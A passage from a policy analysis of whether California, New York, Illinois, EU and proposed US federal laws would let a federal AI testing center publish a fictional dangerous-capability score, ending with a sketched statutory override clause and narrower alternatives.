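California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none would let the Center publish its score of 4 out of 10. These laws regulate what developers publish and let them redact their own secrets. In Congress, the most detailed bill on compulsory testing does not specify whether the public may see the results. A statute that opened test results to the public would have to override several protections, and its drafters would have to decide how much cooperation from developers they were willing to lose.

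### Three state laws

California's SB 53 dates from September 2025 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025)). New York's governor signed the final amendments to its law in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the text. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

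All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer whose group earns more than $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

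| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may redact? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks the redactions? | Nobody, under any set procedure | Nobody yet, though a state office may add reporting rules | An auditor whom the developer hires |
| Which reports can the public not request? | Safety incidents, risks from models used inside the company, employees' warnings | Safety incidents, risks from models used inside the company | The same as in California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
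| When do the main duties start? | 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

Each law allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the original for five years. An attorney general could therefore sue a developer that removed too much, but would first have to suspect that it had. The California text does not require the developer to show officials what it removed.

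Illinois comes closest to a real check. It was the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislators dropped audits from their final text (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The Illinois auditor may read the unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that this happen on its premises and without note-taking. State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and if they ask for more access, they get the report "with redactions".

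In the fictional case, California's SB 53 might not make the Center's score public. It requires the developer to publish assessment results by the day it releases the model, but only for assessments made under the developer's own framework, and the developer could say that the Center's test was not one of them. The developer could also black out the score as a trade secret. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a binding access agreement that kept results secret on both sides might override the duty.

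The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more useful. If the developer wrote that its model "did not reliably complete" a network attack, California's attorney general could argue that the phrase was materially misleading. But he would need to know about the four successes, and § 1905 might stop the Center from telling him.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule applies to disclosure by officials rather than publication by developers. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act must keep confidential the information they obtain in their work, to protect trade secrets, source code and other interests. They may request only data they strictly need. Like § 1905, the article covers this information whoever it came from, so a regulator's own test score could fall within it.

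Article 78 leaves two ways to publish. Its protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. A model's ability to attack networks is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, so this exception would rarely help. Article 78 also leaves intact the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. This preserves warning powers found elsewhere in the law without creating new ones, but it shows that a confidentiality rule need not prevent officials from warning the public. Section 1905 contains no equivalent sentence.

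### Should developers redact their own documents?

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised the drafts of the California and New York laws, along with bills in Michigan and Illinois. He worried that a developer could properly black out a real secret that the public needs to judge a model's danger, and that it could also black out something that only arguably counts as a secret, because nobody would challenge the claim. His evidence is mostly about incentives, since the laws were not yet in force, but the record of unchallenged secrecy claims under the chemicals statute supports him.

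There is also a good case for redactions, and Hattingh accepts much of it. He imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test that any rival could copy once it knew the basic idea. Publishing the idea would penalise the company for doing better safety research. The developer also knows better than an official which details a rival could use. A state office that had to review every blacked-out line would need technical staff it may not have.

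He proposes keeping redactions but limiting them. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. It would send its redactions to the attorney general with reasons. If the attorney general objected, the developer could respond and suggest another way to disclose the information. Neither New York nor Illinois adopted this proposal. The bills he read in those states let the attorney general request unredacted documents, but the final laws do not include that right.

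Hattingh also warns that if laws always yield to trade secrets, developers may come to expect secrecy, which would strengthen a later claim that disclosure takes their property. He slightly overstates the precedent, since *Monsanto* left the government free to publish if it paid. But his advice to set expectations early is sound for test results too. Each model that a developer lends under a promise of secrecy adds to the results that the Center would find hardest to publish later.

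### Federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory. Developers of models above the 10^26 threshold would have to join an Energy Department programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. They could not release such a model without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

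The testing itself would be classified. Each developer would receive a formal report on its own model, and Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with an analysis of the test outcomes and yearly updates. The bill does not mention § 1905, FOIA or publication, so its text leaves the law on business secrets unchanged. In practice, it would keep the results from the public, because FOIA's Exemption 1 would cover a classified score whoever produced it. A later U.S. Senate draft on Marsha Blackburn's website has sections with the same titles, on the duty to take part and the evaluation programme.

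Representative Bob Latta's June 2026 proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would make a different set of records confidential. It would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about security risks or agree to delay a dangerous model. Companies that agreed on a delay would first have to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission and describe the risk. The public could not see the notice or anything derived from it that would reveal its substance. If the fictional developer and a rival agreed to postpone their launches because of the 20-step attack, the government would hold a written account of the danger that it could not release, although the Center's own records of its test would stay under the existing rules.

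Congress can make withholding mandatory, as it did in the Latta amendment. Agencies must withhold the notices "without discretion" under Exemption 3, whereas Exemption 4 only permits an agency to refuse disclosure.

Several other proposals would give the Center a basis in statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for three years and have the Center write voluntary standards and evaluate AI systems, according to FedScoop. A smaller bill, H.R. 9363, would create a centre at NIST with $20 million a year, according to the tracker PolicyRisk. Under *Chrysler*, a power to collect information does not include a power to publish a company's secrets, so a bill that established and funded the Center to evaluate AI systems but did not address disclosure would leave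 § 1905 as it is.

Some of these proposals could reduce what the public learns. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups objected to a House AI bill because it would displace state AI laws. If the displaced laws included the duty to publish assessment results, and the Center gained no power to publish its own, the public would lose a source of results with no replacement. Roll Call described a bill under which private verifiers, licensed through the Center, would check developers twice a year and send it the results. A private verifier's report is information "obtained from a person", so the Center could withhold it under Exemption 4 much more easily than a score its own staff had calculated.

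Hattingh mentions a federal proposal that would make more information public. A developer that wanted protection from liability would have to publish information about its model and could redact only trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety. The proposal covers developers' own disclosures, not government tests, but a drafter could use a similar bargain to offer developers something in exchange for accepting publication of test results.

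### An override clause, piece by piece

None of these texts gives the Center what it needs to publish the fictional score. A clause that did might have seven parts. The wording below is a sketch and is not taken from any bill.

> (a) A "covered result" is any score, finding or conclusion that a federal agency, or anyone working for it, produces by testing an AI model for the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or escape from human control.

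This definition settles whether the government "obtained" its own score from the developer. It covers a result no matter who produced it, so the Center could hire a private laboratory without the score becoming someone else's information. Material that the developer supplied falls outside the definition and keeps its usual protection. Naming the dangers limits the clause to tests with a clear public purpose, so a score for translation or customer service would stay under the present rules.

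> (b) The Director shall publish each covered result, with the conditions of the test, notwithstanding section 1905 of title 18 and section 3710a(c)(7) of title 15, and whether or not the result reveals a trade secret.

The first citation removes the criminal prohibition and the second removes the CRADA rules, including the ban on disclosing a partner's secrets. A vaguer power to "share findings" would invite the same dispute as the NIST statute. The word "shall" matters as much as the citations because, if the Director only "may" publish, the White House could lawfully tell him not to, as it reportedly did in June 2026.

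The statute would need a separate sentence on classification. Congress would probably not want to force the release of a result that endangers national security, but an unlimited exception could defeat the publication requirement. The text could let officials withhold properly classified passages as long as they publish the rest and tell the relevant committees within a week that the result exists and who classified it.

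> (c) No agreement made after this section takes effect may prevent or delay publication. For a model lent earlier under a promise of secrecy, the Director shall publish only if the developer consents or lends the model again.

A developer that signs after the law takes effect knows the terms, which is the government's best answer to a takings claim. Under the clause, test results for earlier models stay confidential, as promised. Congress could instead order their publication and let developers claim compensation, but this would lead to lawsuits and some distrust, and the results would be about ageing models.

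> (d) Exemptions 4 and 5 do not apply to a covered result after the period in subsection (e) or (f) ends. Material listed in subsection (g) is exempt under section 552(b)(3) of title 5.

Removing Exemption 4 stops an agency from refusing requests for results it should already have published, and removing Exemption 5 stops it from withholding a finished score as a draft. This part also makes the duty enforceable, because a journalist who suspected that the Center was withholding a result could request it and sue. The second sentence cites FOIA's Exemption 3 by number, as the Latta amendment does, because a statute passed since 2009 must do so to qualify under that exemption.

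> (e) The Director shall send the developer the proposed text three working days before publication, or 24 hours before if delay would endanger life. The developer may object to factual errors or to material listed in subsection (g), and the Director shall publish its response with the result.

This part would replace today's uneven notice rules with a single deadline of three working days. That is short, but the developer would already know that publication was coming and would have only a page or two to read. It could not object just because the result was embarrassing.

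> (f) The developer may challenge publication only in the D.C. Circuit and only within the notice period. The Director shall withhold the disputed passages for seven days and then publish them unless the court orders otherwise.

A temporary order could delay the score beyond the launch, since a judge may not be able to decide a technical case in a week. Unlike the hold in the chemicals statute, this order would lapse if the week ended without a ruling, unless the developer persuaded the court to extend it. The court would consider only whether the text contained an error or any excluded material, so the developer could not reopen the question of whether a score is a secret.

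> (g) The Director shall not publish model weights, source code, training methods, hidden reasoning, unannounced release dates, or details that would materially help someone carry out an attack.

The first few items protect what a rival could copy, while the last protects the public. It would cover working attack methods, prompts that get past safeguards, and security flaws that the developer has not yet had a reasonable time to fix. The Center could also withhold its test tasks so that developers did not train on them. Officials might interpret "materially help" too broadly, since any statement that a model is dangerous could interest a criminal. The statute could prevent this by stating that a score, a capability level or a product's name is never such a detail.

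The fixed lists in parts (a) and (g) suit test results better than Hattingh's public-interest test would. He prefers a principle because nobody can predict which details in a developer's safety framework will turn out to matter, and he is probably right about frameworks. But test results are far more alike, and officials with two weeks to act need to know what they may publish without first weighing whether disclosure is "necessary". The clause also avoids one constitutional objection to state transparency laws, that they compel companies to speak, because the Center would publish its own findings.

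### The fictional score under the clause

If the clause had been in force before the developer lent its model, the Center could publish the test results before the launch, even if the developer was determined to stop it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tue 1 December | The testers count four successes in ten runs |
| Wed 2 December | The Center sends the developer its proposed text |
| Mon 7 December | The notice period ends, and the developer sues over the passages that give its name and the score |
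| Tue 8 December | The Center publishes everything the developer has not disputed, including a general warning |
| Mon 14 December | The hold ends, and the Center publishes the name and the score unless the court has ordered otherwise |
| Tue 15 December | The model goes on sale |

The published text would state that the testers used a version without safeguards and a simulated network. It would also give the number of runs, so a careful reader could see how uncertain the figure is. It would omit the launch date, the developer's documentation and the transcripts. If the developer did not sue, the public would have the full text on 8 December, a week before the launch. If it sued, a hospital might get one day's notice of which product to watch, compared with none under the present rules.

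The outcome would be different if the developer had lent the model under an older promise of secrecy. The Center could then issue a warning that named nobody, or buy access on 15 December and repeat the test on the public version.

### Objections, and some replies

Developers may stop lending their models if they know the Center will publish bad scores, because access is voluntary and they can launch without the test. UK AISI's reports on named models show that publication and voluntary access can coexist, but they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a law that allowed publication over their objection two weeks before launch.

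The Center had published about five of its roughly 40 evaluations by May 2026. Suppose a publication law had led some developers to withdraw from testing, cutting the number of evaluations to 20, and the Center had published all of them. The public would have seen 20 results instead of five, while federal network defenders would have seen 20 instead of 40. Whether that would be better overall depends on whether private companies and hospitals would do more with the results they gained than federal agencies would have done with the ones they lost. If the developers that withdrew had the most dangerous models, the public might be worse off too.

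Publication without consent therefore fits best with compulsory access. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is one model for compelling access, and Congress could add the override clause to a similar testing duty. A developer could then no longer avoid publication by refusing the test, but it would have a stronger takings claim. Congress could weaken that claim by offering something in return, such as protection from some lawsuits or the right to sell to federal agencies.

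Compulsion is less effective at securing candour. A law can require a company to deliver its weights, but it can't easily make the company's engineers explain which prompts bring out the model's full ability or mention a weakness that the testers have missed. With less help, the Center might record 1 success in 10 attempts instead of 4, and publish a figure that makes the model look safer than it is. The clause reduces this risk by protecting what engineers hand over, and Congress could penalise false answers to testers. But an engineer could still answer every question truthfully and volunteer nothing. This seems to be the hardest objection to meet, because a loss of candour would make the tests themselves less accurate and outsiders would not notice it.

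Competitors may learn too much from published results. The developer loses little if the model is about to go on sale, since a rival could buy access on 15 December and run its own test. It loses more if it plans to keep the model for its own use for a year, and the announcement might push other laboratories, including foreign ones, to develop the same ability. Publishing a capability level instead of a score would reduce that loss and serve most hospitals about as well.

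The Center could also publish a wrong or misleading result. It might misconfigure a test, or the public might assume that a result for a version without safeguards applies to the version on sale. Corrections seldom get as much attention as the first report. The notice period gives the developer a chance to catch errors, and its response would appear beside the result. Large developers could also answer with their own test results, but notice and a response would not fully protect a small company whose only product the government had called dangerous.

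On the other hand, a duty to publish would make results comparable across models. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 pointed out that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures, so each developer describes its tests in its own way. If the government applied one test to every model and published the results, buyers could compare products and outside researchers could criticise the method.

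Publication would also expose the government to scrutiny. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Center seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the department's decision. If the Center had been required to publish its findings, Anthropic's customers and Congress could have compared them with that decision.

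### Narrower laws

Congress does not have to choose between the full clause and the present rules. It could authorise less, or later, publication.

| Law | What the public would learn in the fictional case | When | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to issue a bare warning | An AI system can now take over a company network without human help | 1 December | Buyers don't know which product to watch |
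| A duty to publish a capability level at release | Company X's model is in the highest category for cyberattacks | 15 December | Researchers can't check how close the model was to the boundary |
| A duty to publish the score at release | The model completed the attack in 4 of 10 runs, without safeguards | 15 December | Network operators get no time to prepare for this product |
| The full clause | The same, with the developer's name | 8 to 14 December | Developers have the most reason to withdraw or hold back |

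The Center can probably already issue a bare warning, so the first law would mainly remove doubt. It could state that an official commits no offence by describing a danger without naming a company, even if specialists guess which company it is. This would protect officials and place little burden on developers.

More developers would accept a law that allowed publication only at release, because publishing then would not reveal an unannounced product or a launch plan. The law would have to explicitly mention the version without safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the Center's score for that version remained secret after the launch.

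For voluntary access, the best approach seems to be a bare warning before release that doesn't name the model, followed by a score published with the model's name on the day of release. This resembles what UK AISI already does, and it would have given the public both the warning and the score by 15 December. It would not give advance notice about a particular model, which Congress might allow only for the rare result that officials consider an immediate danger to life.

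A release-based law would also not cover models that developers use internally and never sell. The three state laws require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from such models, but keep those summaries from the public. A federal statute could set a fixed date instead, for example by requiring the Center to publish a model's capability level one year after the test if the developer has still not released it.
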